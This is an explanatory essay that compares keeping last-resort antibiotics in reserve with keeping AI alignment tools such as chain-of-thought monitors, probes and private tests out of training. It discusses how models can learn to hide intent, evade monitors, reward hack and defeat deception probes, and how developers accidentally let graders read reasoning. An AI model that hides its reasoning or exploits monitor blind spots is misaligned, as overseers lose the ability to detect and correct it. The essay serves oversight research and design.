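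The definition of Reserve is the least settled part of the scheme. To join the essential list, a Reserve drug needs "proven activity" against bacteria that WHO ranks as critical or high priority, but Zanichelli and colleagues point out that WHO has not made clear how much evidence counts as proof. Some Watch drugs, such as meropenem and vancomycin, also treat infections with these bacteria. GARDP (2025), a partnership that develops antibiotics, asked the committee to revise the definition to reflect how doctors treat patients. Which drug is the last resort also depends on what a hospital can get. In poorer countries it may be vancomycin or a carbapenem, which WHO puts in Watch. The committee postponed any change until it has reviewed the whole scheme, and expects to consider a proposal in 2027.

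WHO also has four criteria for judging whether a new antibiotic is innovative: a new chemical class, a new target, a new mode of action, and no cross-resistance to other classes. Cross-resistance means that a change that protects a microbe from one drug also protects it from another. The definition of Reserve does not yet use these criteria, although cross-resistance can make a drug less effective even when doctors rarely use it.

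### Avoparcin and vancomycin

European farmers once mixed the antibiotic avoparcin into feed to make chickens, pigs and cattle grow faster. Avoparcin is chemically similar to vancomycin, and bacteria that resist one generally resist the other. Farmers used far more avoparcin than doctors used vancomycin. *Vancomycin drug resistance, an emerging threat to animal and public health* reports that Denmark used more than 24,000 kg of avoparcin in animals and 24 kg of vancomycin in people.

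*Use of antimicrobial growth promoters in food animals and Enterococcus faecium resistance* compares 14 poultry flocks. Researchers found vancomycin-resistant enterococci, a type of gut bacteria, in five of the eight flocks raised conventionally and in none of the six raised without growth promoters. If growth promoters made no difference, all five affected flocks would be conventional only about 3 per cent of the time. Some patients carried resistant strains when they entered hospital for the first time, even though they had never taken antibiotics. *Looking Back to Amycolatopsis* treats this as a sign that the bacteria had reached them through food.

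Denmark banned avoparcin in 1995, and the European Union followed in 1997. By 2005, fewer than 3 per cent of *Enterococcus faecium* samples from Danish broiler chickens were resistant to vancomycin. The *Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program* attributes this fall largely to the ban. Resistant strains also became rarer in livestock across Europe but never disappeared.

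The fall in resistance after the ban is better evidence than the flock comparison, though it was in chickens, not hospital patients. Doctors' use of vancomycin matters too. *Illustrative examples of probable transfer of resistance determinants from food animals* reports that human use of vancomycin in the United States rose nearly sixfold between 1984 and 1994. Banning a close relative of vancomycin removes one source of selection pressure, but a hospital still has to restrict vancomycin itself.

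### A fungicide and a medicine with the same target

The mould *Aspergillus fumigatus* can cause invasive aspergillosis, which kills an estimated 500,000 people a year. Doctors usually treat it with azoles, but farmers spray similar compounds on crops, and in some hospitals more than a fifth of infections now resist azoles. Olorofim, a new drug, still works against those strains because it blocks a different target, the enzyme DHODH, which the mould needs to make the building blocks of DNA. The farm fungicide ipflufenoquin blocks the same enzyme.

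van Rhijn, Storer and colleagues (2023), in *Aspergillus fumigatus strains that evolve resistance to the agrochemical fungicide ipflufenoquin*, exposed a fast-mutating laboratory strain to the fungicide. They isolated nine resistant colonies, which had three different mutations in the gene for DHODH, and all nine also resisted olorofim. When the researchers put each mutation into an ordinary strain, it too resisted both chemicals.

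They then grew six kinds of mutant together with the unmutated strain, without either chemical. Only one kind declined relative to the unmutated strain. If the others behaved the same way outdoors, resistance would persist even after farmers stopped spraying.

This is laboratory evidence, and some of the researchers worked for F2G, the company developing olorofim. *Review of the novel antifungal drug olorofim (F901318)* reports that a baseline survey of 1,423 mould samples found no olorofim resistance.

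The timing was still poor. EPA (2021), the US environmental regulator, proposed to register ipflufenoquin for almonds and fruits such as apples, and concluded that it posed no risks of concern for humans. EPA did not discuss resistance to medicines in its announcement. F2G and its partner Shionogi (2026) did not announce positive results from olorofim's phase 3 trial until June 2026, and they still had to submit those results to regulators.

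EPA's *Framework for Interagency Collaboration to Review Potential Antibacterial and Antifungal Resistance Risks* (2024) created a working group with US health and agriculture agencies to advise on pesticides that could make a medicine less effective, including those that block the enzyme DHODH. The framework is not binding. A company may keep a drug's mechanism confidential during trials, so the agencies signed an agreement to share such information.

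Other pairs may follow. *Dual use of antifungals in medicine and agriculture* warns of a similar overlap between the experimental medicine fosmanogepix and the fungicide aminopyrifen.

These cases support the idea that restricting a drug can fail if others freely use a close relative, where "close" means that the same mutation defeats both drugs. *Molecular Mechanism Underlying Resistance Variation to the Novel Agrochemical Quinofumelin* found that strains of a crop fungus resistant to quinofumelin also resisted ipflufenoquin, but showed no cross-resistance to nine other fungicides. Cross-resistance can also be partial. The mutants that van Rhijn and colleagues selected with ipflufenoquin were less resistant to olorofim than mutants selected with olorofim itself.

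### Four questions about an alignment tool

A developer can ask similar questions about a tool for detecting misbehaviour:

- How much does it reveal that other tools miss?
- How easily could the developer rebuild it?
- How much would training on it improve the model?
- How closely does it resemble something already in the training signal?

The table gives rough answers for five kinds of tool. In a behavioural audit, people or AI agents question a model freely and look for faults. A private scenario test is a held-out evaluation that uses prepared situations the developer keeps secret.

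| Tool | What it adds | Rebuilding it | Gain from training on it | Closest thing in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Plans and reasons in words that a person can check | New monitors are easy to make, but they read the same text | Uncertain, and the model may learn to hide its intent | Ratings of the final answer |
| Probes | Signs of misbehaviour that the model does not write down | Cheap with labelled examples, if the model still represents the concept readably | Large for some known faults, such as false claims | Reward models, which have a similar structure |
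| Other interpretability methods | Concepts and steps of reasoning that nobody had labelled in advance | Slow, and may need new research | Unclear, and many are too slow to run on every example | Probes, where the developer trains on them |
| Behavioural audits | Faults that nobody thought to test for | Easy to repeat, but auditors may look in the same places | Large, because they find behaviour that users would meet | Ratings of the final answer |
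| Private scenario tests | Scores that developers can compare across models | New scenarios take work and break the comparison with old scores | Large for the situations tested, less certain beyond them | Training tasks of a similar design |

There is some evidence that probes add something useful. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes with language models that monitored AI agents for sabotage. For every agent tested on one benchmark, BashArena, a probe caught more sabotage than any language-model monitor when each was allowed to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless steps. However, the comparison covered about a quarter of the steps, and one of the strongest monitors, Claude Opus 5.5, was tested only on a different benchmark.

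*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that a model can do well on every measure of the quality of its chain of thought and still evade monitors. A developer deciding whether to protect the chain of thought should therefore measure how much misbehaviour monitors catch by reading it, as well as how clear it is.

The gain from training depends on the type of misbehaviour as well as the type of tool. The case for training is stronger against careless work than against scheming, so a developer could reasonably train on a probe for careless work and keep a probe for scheming out of training. WHO similarly puts different cephalosporins in different groups.

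That works only if the two probes fail in different ways. Private scenario tests can have the same problem. A developer might keep every item secret but train on tasks written by the same team from the same templates, and the model could then learn to recognise the format. Training on those tasks would make the secret items less useful, much as feeding avoparcin to livestock selected for bacteria resistant to vancomycin. Someone who knows both the secret items and the training tasks would have to check whether they resemble each other, as the US agencies now try to do with pesticides and medicines.

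### When detectors miss the same cases

The cost of such resemblance is easy to underestimate. If detector A misses a share m₁ of cases, detector B misses a share m₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then both miss

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

A correlation of 0 means that B is no more or less likely to miss a case when A misses it. The table shows the result when each detector misses 10 per cent of cases.

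| Correlation | Cases that both miss | Share of A's misses that B also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82% |

At a correlation of 0.5, detector B misses over half of what A misses. A much worse detector, one that misses half of all cases, would serve the developer slightly better if its misses were independent of A's. Only 5 per cent of cases would then be missed by both.

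A correlation also doesn't show which cases the detectors miss, and that matters once training begins. Suppose both detectors always miss one kind of cheating, which makes up 5 per cent of cases, and their misses are independent on everything else. If each misses 10 per cent of cases overall, the correlation is 0.47, and B catches nearly half of what A misses before training. But if the developer trains on A, the model has most to gain from the kind of cheating that both detectors always miss. As that kind becomes a larger share of the cheating, the share of A's misses that B catches falls towards zero. If the same correlation were spread evenly over all kinds of cheating, B would keep catching about half of A's misses.

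Measurements from 2026 suggest that monitors reading the same text catch largely the same cases. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested whether monitors could tell from a model's chain of thought that some influence had shifted its behaviour. The researchers used five monitors, which differed in language model or instructions. They also calculated a combined result, counting a case as detected if any of the five flagged it.

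| Setting | Influence | Single monitors | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Implicit | 4–23% | 27% |
| S1 | Explicit | Not compared here | 88% |
| S3 | Implicit | 14–20% | 21% |
| S3 | Explicit | Not compared here | 62% |

In S3, the five monitors together caught 21 per cent of the implicit cases, about one percentage point more than the best of them alone. Five independent monitors with the same detection rates would together have caught more than half. Most likely, the text contained too little evidence of the influence for any monitor to find.

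Better monitors may not solve this. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found that monitors become more alike as they become competent enough to use, which leaves developers less diversity to exploit. It also found that the average correlation between pairs of monitors barely predicts how much a developer gains by combining them. A developer choosing a reserve would do better to collect examples of known misbehaviour and count how many of each kind get past all the candidate tools.

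Tools that inspect different material might overlap less, but the evidence is weak. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports no false alarms when a monitor of a model's internal features and a simple rule about sentence wording had to agree. But the task was a toy grammar problem, and the rule gave no false alarms by itself, so requiring both to agree could not have produced any. The result also concerns false alarms, whereas a reserve's usefulness depends on what the tools miss.

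### Whether fresh probes can replace used ones

Some researchers think it is acceptable to train on probes but not on the chain of thought, because a developer can build new probes from different examples, at different layers of the model, or after training has finished. But if training teaches a model to stop writing its plans down, a new monitor will read the same uninformative text as the old one. The small gain from combining five monitors is consistent with this point about the chain of thought.

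The claim about probes is less secure. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that models learned to cheat on a coding task through ordinary reinforcement learning, with no probe in the reward, and that general deception probes then became little better than guessing at detecting the cheating. A new probe built from examples of the cheating identified it perfectly, which shows that the information was still in the activations. But a developer worried about an unknown kind of misbehaviour has no examples from which to build such a probe, and the general probes, which might have caught something unexpected, failed here.

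For probes, it may be more important to hold back examples than the classifier itself. If a developer uses every known case of deception to build the probe used in training, a second probe built from the same cases will probably miss the same things. Holding back whole kinds of deception, rather than just a random tenth of the examples, gives the second probe a better chance of catching what the first one misses.

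Researchers also disagree about how useful it is to keep the chain of thought out of training. Some interpretability researchers expect models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, whatever developers do, and would rather put the effort into tools that read models' internals. If they are right, protecting the chain of thought this way preserves it as a check only temporarily.

A developer could act on both views by keeping all of the chain of thought out of training and using some probes for training and others for measurement. Outside evaluators have fewer choices because many can read a model's text but not its activations. For them, the chain of thought may already be the last resort, as vancomycin is for a hospital that cannot get newer antibiotics.

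## Keeping held-back tools out of the reward

Once a developer decides to keep the chain of thought out of training, every team that builds a training task has to follow that decision. Each task comes with a grader, the program or model that computes the reward. If a team sends the grader a full transcript of each attempt, the grader receives the reasoning along with the answer, and training then shapes reasoning that the developer meant to leave alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made this mistake, Anthropic more than once.

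### What developers have promised and what they have reported

A company that reports how it trained an existing model is still free to train the next one differently. If it also makes a commitment about future models, outsiders can later check whether it kept its word.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers its model Claude Mythos Preview, says the company does not train against chains of thought or against monitors that read activations, with two exceptions. First, filters that could read the chain of thought helped select transcripts from earlier models, which Mythos Preview then learned to imitate. Second, a technical error let some graders read the reasoning.

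Anthropic also reports that it does not train directly on its alignment audits or on the monitors it runs during reinforcement learning and after deployment. It keeps public test sets out of training with canary strings, unique character sequences that test authors put in their files so that developers can find and exclude those files. It did not build close copies of its alignment evaluations for training.

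Part of Anthropic's risk assessment depends on these practices. In a test, its training monitor reliably flagged about 90 per cent of known reward hacks. The monitor withstood a single attempt to disguise the cheating, but not repeated attempts with feedback. Anthropic considers the repeated attempts unrealistically severe because it does not train on the monitor. That reason would no longer hold if a team mistakenly put the monitor's score into a reward.

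OpenAI describes its grading of chains of thought as accidental, which implies it already had a rule against the practice. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, on 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning under which automated graders should not be able to see a model's reasoning. OpenAI presented them as current best practice that it expects to revise, which is weaker than a commitment. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not apply to filters like Anthropic's, which select examples for a model to imitate.

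The same proposal discusses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September OpenAI called them "an aspirational north star", but by November it was reporting them as a practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases as already introduced, and says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release. OpenAI also evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and has added monitorability results to the system cards (the documents that accompany a model's release) of o3 and three GPT-5 models.

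In 2025, Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers publish such results, agree on standard evaluations of monitorability, and use the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier copy of the model. A developer that deploys a model whose design leaves no readable chain of thought might explain the decision in the system card. Korbak and colleagues did not ask for a complete ban on training against the chain of thought.

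Many Google DeepMind researchers signed that paper, but they spoke for themselves, not for the company. Nanda also spoke for himself when he argued that researchers should study training on internals.

### How graders came to read the reasoning

In the earliest published case, Anthropic exposed Claude Opus 4's chain of thought to the signal that scored the model's behaviour in training. The case became public through Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, which METR, an independent evaluation organisation, reviewed. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* attributes the exposure to Anthropic not having decided whether it wanted to avoid this kind of training. Inspecting the code would not have caught this, since the code may have done what its programmers intended. By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had stated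 that it did not train on chains of thought.

In the next case, a technical error exposed some of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning to the reward during training. The error affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, most of them near the end of training, and Anthropic disclosed it in the model's system card. Redwood Research thinks these samples could plausibly have influenced the model's behaviour despite their small number, because they came so late. It argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process to prevent the same error from happening again.

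A much larger error affected the same model, Mythos Preview. In some training environments (a task together with its software and grader), the reward code could read the chain of thought, and in some cases so could reward models. These environments covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. Anthropic disclosed the error in April 2026 and said it affected about 8 per cent of the model's reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The error also affected at least two other models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's account does not explain how staff found the error, and the company redacted part of the passage to protect intellectual property.

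Later that month Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and reviewed the environments. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reports that over 10 per cent of the environments in use had faults such as reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings. ITmedia does not connect the freeze with the chain-of-thought error, so it is unclear whether the review covered what graders could read.

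Redwood Research also notes in Anthropic's favour that the company's risk report relied little on the chain of thought. Redwood does not treat these errors as typical of the care Anthropic takes with the main parts of its safety plan.

The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought out of training, and noted that OpenAI's models seemed to state an intention to misbehave quite readily. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. Language models that graded transcripts had been able to read the reasoning of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that this affected 1.5 per cent of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the problem by building an automatic system to detect this kind of training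 and running it on past training runs, and the system can now check new runs too.

Redwood's earlier praise shows how little outsiders can infer from a model that seems candid. OpenAI did invite scrutiny by giving Redwood a draft of its findings and adding answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication. Whether any of these exposures made the models harder to monitor is a separate question.

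A later problem reported at Anthropic may also belong on this list, but the case is less clear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review written by Claude. According to a Russian news article, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), Claude objected in the review that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly. The article does not specify which data. If the mechanism was meant to keep evaluation material out of training, this would be another failure of the same type.

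The article also describes a failure unrelated to rewards that is relevant to anyone designing a check. A setting meant only for Anthropic's employees turned off logging and some safety filters on platforms where contractors rated conversations, so no monitoring system received the traffic. The problem lasted 11 months and covered 133 million conversations. Anthropic said that finding it was a reason to think other unknown problems were more likely. If one setting can disable both a safeguard and its records, the developer may have no way to notice that the safeguard is off.

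### Owners, registers and approval

Redwood Research speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel, that any of them could have exposed the chain of thought, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. Even if each of 100 teams had only a 1 per cent chance of exposing the reasoning in a given training run, the chance that at least one would do so is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

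A developer can start by making one person responsible for the rule on each held-back tool. That person writes down what the rule forbids, which would have helped with Claude Opus 4, and tells every team that builds environments. They also need the authority to stop a training run, because otherwise a team with a deadline can treat the rule as advice.

The owner then needs a register that lists each grader's inputs (the task, the answer, records of tool use, the chain of thought, any probe scores), the person who last changed them, and the models trained with that grader. It is better to generate the register automatically from the exact input each grader receives than to rely on programmers' descriptions, because a programmer who exposes the chain of thought by accident will not list it.

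Besides graders, the register needs to list the filters that choose transcripts for a model to imitate and the transcripts themselves, since both provide a training signal. Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview learned early in training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A register that covers only the current run would omit that history.

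A grader should receive the chain of thought only after the owner approves it. The shared training software can enforce this by removing the reasoning from every transcript before the transcript reaches a grader, so a team has to ask to have it put back. If a team forgets the rule, the grader still doesn't receive the reasoning. This does not remove reasoning that the model writes in its answer, and Redwood Research believes Anthropic's models sometimes write reasoning there.

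The records also have to be kept long enough for someone to investigate. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing transcripts where nobody can edit them. Outside assessors need such records too, and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI has agreed to let one of them, Apollo Research, examine its records of interventions in training.

None of this has to take much work. Redwood guesses that someone could have found the larger Anthropic error in a few hours, and that one person could have set up a process to catch most faulty environments before training in a couple of weeks. These are outsiders' estimates, and Redwood calls its account of events inside Anthropic wild speculation. But the estimates would have to be far too low for the work to be a serious obstacle for a company that trains leading models. In its review of the OpenAI case, Redwood warns against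 focusing too much on this one mistake, because other features of training may affect the chain of thought more.

### How many episodes to inspect

A simple audit takes a random sample of episodes and examines exactly what the grader received in each. If a share f of episodes has the fault, the chance that n samples all miss it is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault, the auditor needs n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f), which is close to 3 ÷ f when f is small. The table applies this formula to the published cases.

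| Case | Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 22% | About 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, smaller error | 0.01% | 99% | About 30,000 |

An audit of 100 episodes, the number Redwood suggests, would miss the Mythos Preview error only about once in 4,000 audits. It would miss an error the size of OpenAI's more than a fifth of the time. The Opus 4.6 error had a rate of at most 0.01 per cent, so even 30,000 samples might not be enough to catch it.

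These figures assume that the auditor recognises the fault every time it appears. If the auditor notices it only half the time, an 8 per cent fault is as hard to find as a 4 per cent one, and about one in 60 audits of 100 samples will miss it. An auditor who does not know that graders should never see the reasoning may miss the fault however many samples they read. Redwood's own estimate applies only if someone has explained this clearly, which may not have happened at Anthropic.

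A fault could also affect a lot of training despite a clean result. After 100 samples without a fault, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that the fault affects less than about 3 per cent of episodes. Redwood supposes that the whole run for GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). If so, and if attempts were of typical length, 1.5 per cent of attempts would contain about 150 billion tokens.

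Auditors can find the fault with far fewer episodes if they sample from every environment instead of at random, because the fault is usually in a grader's code and so affects every episode that the grader scores. Suppose a developer has 2,000 environments, and one with a faulty grader supplies 0.01 per cent of all episodes. Random sampling needs about 30,000 episodes to find it with 95 per cent confidence. Taking one episode from each environment requires only 2,000, and is certain to find the fault if it appears in every episode. To find an intermittent fault, such as one that exposes the reasoning only in very long transcripts, auditors would need several episodes from each environment, including some of the longest.

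Timing matters for the same reason. If a fault affected 0.01 per cent of all episodes, and all of them fell in the last hundredth of training, it would affect 1 per cent of the episodes in that stretch, and about 300 samples from it would be enough. Redwood suggests directing some audits at the parts of training that influence the model most.

Software can also search the grader's input in every episode for the model's reasoning. Exact copies then can't be missed because they fell outside a sample. The search may still miss a summary of the reasoning, which a grader could use just as well.

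### Changing only the held-back material

Redwood Research proposes a test in which a tester takes random episodes, changes only the chain of thought, and runs the reward function again. If the reward changes, it depends on the reasoning, regardless of what the register lists. The test does not depend on reading code or transcripts.

For a grader that follows fixed rules, one changed reward is proof. A language model used as a grader may give different scores to the same transcript, so the tester has to separate the effect of the reasoning from this noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of repeated scores for the same transcript, and δ the average shift that the altered reasoning causes. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the tester needs roughly

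n = 15.7 × (σ ÷ δ)²

transcripts, each scored once as written and once altered. A shift half as large as the noise takes about 63 transcripts. One a tenth as large takes about 1,570, and one a hundredth as large takes about 157,000. Averages can also hide an effect, because a grader may raise some scores and lower others. The tester should therefore check whether the altered pairs differ more widely than repeated scores of the same text do.

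OpenAI ran a related comparison after its own error and found no easily measured effect of the reasoning on the rewards. Redwood replied that graders might still have disagreed in about 1 per cent of cases without the comparison detecting it. The test is therefore good at detecting when a grader uses the reasoning heavily, but much worse at ruling out slight use. This is a reason to remove graders' access to the reasoning altogether, even when tests find no effect.

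How a tester alters the reasoning matters as much as the number of transcripts. Redwood describes a hypothetical grader that lowers the reward only when the model's reasoning mentions a wish for power, which happens in one in a thousand of the affected episodes. Rewording the reasoning at random would almost never trigger this grader. A tester should therefore insert passages that a grader might react to, such as an admission of cheating, an insult or a harmful plan, and also try deleting the reasoning. The owner can check the test by planting a grader known to read the chain of thought and seeing whether the test catches it.

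To check whether a held-back probe affects the reward, the tester can replace its scores with random numbers and see whether any reward changes. To check whether a held-out evaluation has leaked into the training data, the developer can search the data for the evaluation's canary string, although the search will miss a copy if someone has paraphrased it or removed the string.

### Granting an exception

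An absolute rule might prevent some worthwhile training, since Korbak and colleagues allow that scoring a model's reasoning could sometimes be worth a small loss of monitorability. A developer therefore needs someone outside the team requesting an exception to decide whether to approve it.

In hospitals that require a specialist's approval for certain antibiotics, the ward doctor wants the drug for a current patient, and the specialist also has to consider future patients. In AI development, the person who approves training on a held-back tool should not depend on the training run's success for a bonus or promotion. OpenAI might give this job to its Safety Advisory Group, which may review decisions about a model's safeguards, or to the board committee that may oversee those decisions. But OpenAI requires its safety reviews when a model moves from one stage to the next, and a team can change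 a grader in the middle of a stage, so requests to train on a held-back tool would need their own review.

The hospital in Córdoba discussed each case only after dispensing the drug, because an infection can get worse while a patient waits. A training run is rarely so urgent, so the developer can wait for a decision on whether to use a held-back tool before starting. A discussion afterwards would come too late to keep the tool out of that run.

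A request should name the tool, the model and the fault that the training is supposed to correct, and explain why no expendable tool would do. Before approving it, the owner should have:

- a saved copy of the model from just before the exception begins;
- a second tool that stays out of the run and catches known misbehaviour that the first one misses;
- measurements of how well both tools work on the saved copy;
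- a limit on the number of episodes, and a fall in monitorability that would end the run early;
- an agreement to disclose the exception in the model's system card.

The second tool is the hardest of these to provide and the most important, because the tool used in training cannot show whether alignment really improved. The limit on episodes matters because cheating can fall at first and then return, as in the three-behaviour example.

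A short trial can show whether the full exception is worth having. The developer trains two copies of a model for a few episodes, one with the held-back tool in the reward and one without, and compares them using the second tool. The comparison will miss harm that appears only with longer training, so if the result is good, the developer should run a slightly longer trial before anyone approves a full run.

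A specialist who refuses one antibiotic can usually recommend another, and the owner of a held-back tool should also try to suggest an alternative. The alternative needs checking too, because a new probe built from the same examples as the held-back one may be too similar to it.

Each approval should also expire when the training run it was granted for ends. If teams can carry an approval over to the next model, the tool gradually becomes part of ordinary training without anyone deciding it should. The tool's owner should count requests and approvals, because a tool that nearly every team gets permission to train on is no longer held back.

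After an accidental exposure, the developer faces the same decision about whether to make an exception, because continuing with the affected model means making one that nobody requested. The developer can instead return to a copy from before the fault and repeat the training. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026, when it saw signs of reward hacking in Mythos Preview and, as ITmedia reports, discarded three days of training. A company of that size can afford to repeat three days. The larger chain-of-thought error affected three models, so fully undoing it would have meant repeating parts of three training runs.

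## Limiting indirect use of held-back tools

A developer can keep a tool out of every grader and still let it shape the model. Suppose a company runs a private test on five versions of a model and releases the one with the best score. No score was used as a reward, but the test helped decide which model people use. Running the test does no damage unless the company acts on the result by choosing between versions, retraining until a model passes, or redesigning the training after a failure.

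### Choosing, retrying and redesigning

Choosing the version with the best score can make that score misleadingly high. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test versions in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, luck would have made the highest score too high by about twice the usual random error of a single score. (Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.) A developer who releases the version with the cleanest alignment score has the same problem. Testing that version again on fresh items would correct for the lucky score, but would not reveal a fault that the test always misses.

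Retrying can be worse. If every model a recipe produces is misaligned, and a test independently misses each one with a probability of 10 per cent, the chance that at least one of n models passes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Models tried | Chance of a pass, one test | Chance of a pass, two tests with independent misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 22 | 90% | 20% |

After 22 attempts, the developer will probably have a model that passed, and that model is certain to be misaligned. A developer should therefore report the failed attempts along with the model it chose.

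This is still very little selection compared with training. Picking one model out of 22 takes at most log₂ 22, or about 4.5, bits of information (one bit answers one yes-or-no question). When a pass or fail goes into the reward, each episode can contribute up to one bit, so a million episodes can contribute up to a million. Most of that will be noise or repetition. But if even one bit in a thousand affected how the model gets past the test, that would be 1,000 bits, and a developer would have to choose among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models to match that by hand.

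Even a few bits of information from a held-back test can be too many. If the test misses 10 per cent of misaligned models, finding one that passes takes only about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10). But choosing among existing models can only find one that the test already misses, so the test will still catch 90 per cent of the misaligned models in the next batch, whereas a model trained on the test's score may pass every time.

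That advantage shrinks when the developer keeps the recipe as well as the model. As *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* acknowledges, developers use the scores of earlier ideas to decide what to try next. Suppose the test misses 5 per cent of the models from half of the misaligned recipes and 15 per cent from the other half, an average of 10 per cent. If the developer keeps only recipes whose first model passed, three quarters of the surviving misaligned recipes are the harder kind to catch, and the average miss rate rises to 12.5 per cent. After another round it is 14 per cent. Selection works on recipes much as it does on bacteria, because later models inherit whatever helped the earlier ones pass.

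When engineers redesign training after a failure, they use more information than a pass or fail. They read the transcripts, guess at the cause and write training data to correct it. This is often the right thing to do. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* lists being able to test remedies against the detector as a benefit of detecting misalignment, and adds that a more robust detector makes this more useful. But a remedy may only teach the model to behave well in scenarios like the one it failed.

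OpenAI describes a related danger in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). When developers catch misbehaviour in deployment, they turn it into new evaluations and try to improve their models' scores. Over time this could select for models that misbehave only where they expect nobody to notice.

### Two algorithms for reusing a held-out set

Statisticians have studied how often an analyst can reuse a held-out set before its scores become misleading. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 data points with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled every point at random, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50 per cent. They used half the points for training and held out the rest, then built a classifier from 500 attributes that happened to correlate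 with the label in the same direction in both halves. It scored over 63 per cent on the held-out half because they had already used those points to choose the attributes.

Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a new classifier is.
2. The algorithm works out the answer on the training data and on the held-out data.
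3. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with noise added, and deducts one from a budget B.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth until the analyst has asked B questions on which the training data were misleading. Leaving out a constant and a smaller logarithmic factor, the number of held-out items this takes is

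√B × ln(m ÷ β) ÷ τ²,

where m is the total number of questions. Since m appears only inside a logarithm, the analyst can ask a huge number of questions, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

The constant is large, however. For 100 questions, a margin of 10 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, the proof requires about 1.4 million held-out items, even with a budget of one. A developer who fixed 100 models in advance and tested each once would need only 415. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings to be used directly, and their method worked in an experiment with 10,000 held-out points and looser settings.

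A held-back alignment test may have no training score to compare against, because the developer kept it out of training. Dwork and colleagues note that any other estimate can be used instead. A developer could therefore get a first estimate from an expendable test and use the held-back test only to confirm it.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) presented a simpler algorithm for competitions in which entrants submit many times and see a score each time. The Ladder stores the lowest error rate so far. If a new entry beats it by more than a fixed step, the Ladder releases the new rate, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old rate, so entrants learn nothing from small changes in the error rate.

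With n test items and k submissions, the gap between the reported best score and the true one is, with high probability, at most of the order of

(log k ÷ n)^(1/3).

On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes that error ten times as large, but raises the Ladder's bound by only about a quarter. This is partly because the Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far, not the score of every entry.

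Two later papers report limits that matter for alignment tests. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can overfit severely when the test is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. If ten teams in one company each see their own scores and share what they learn, they are in effect one entrant with ten accounts.

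### What a decade of reuse did to ImageNet

These guarantees cover the worst case, and in practice reuse can do much less harm. Researchers tuned image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) then built a new set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and tested existing classifiers on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

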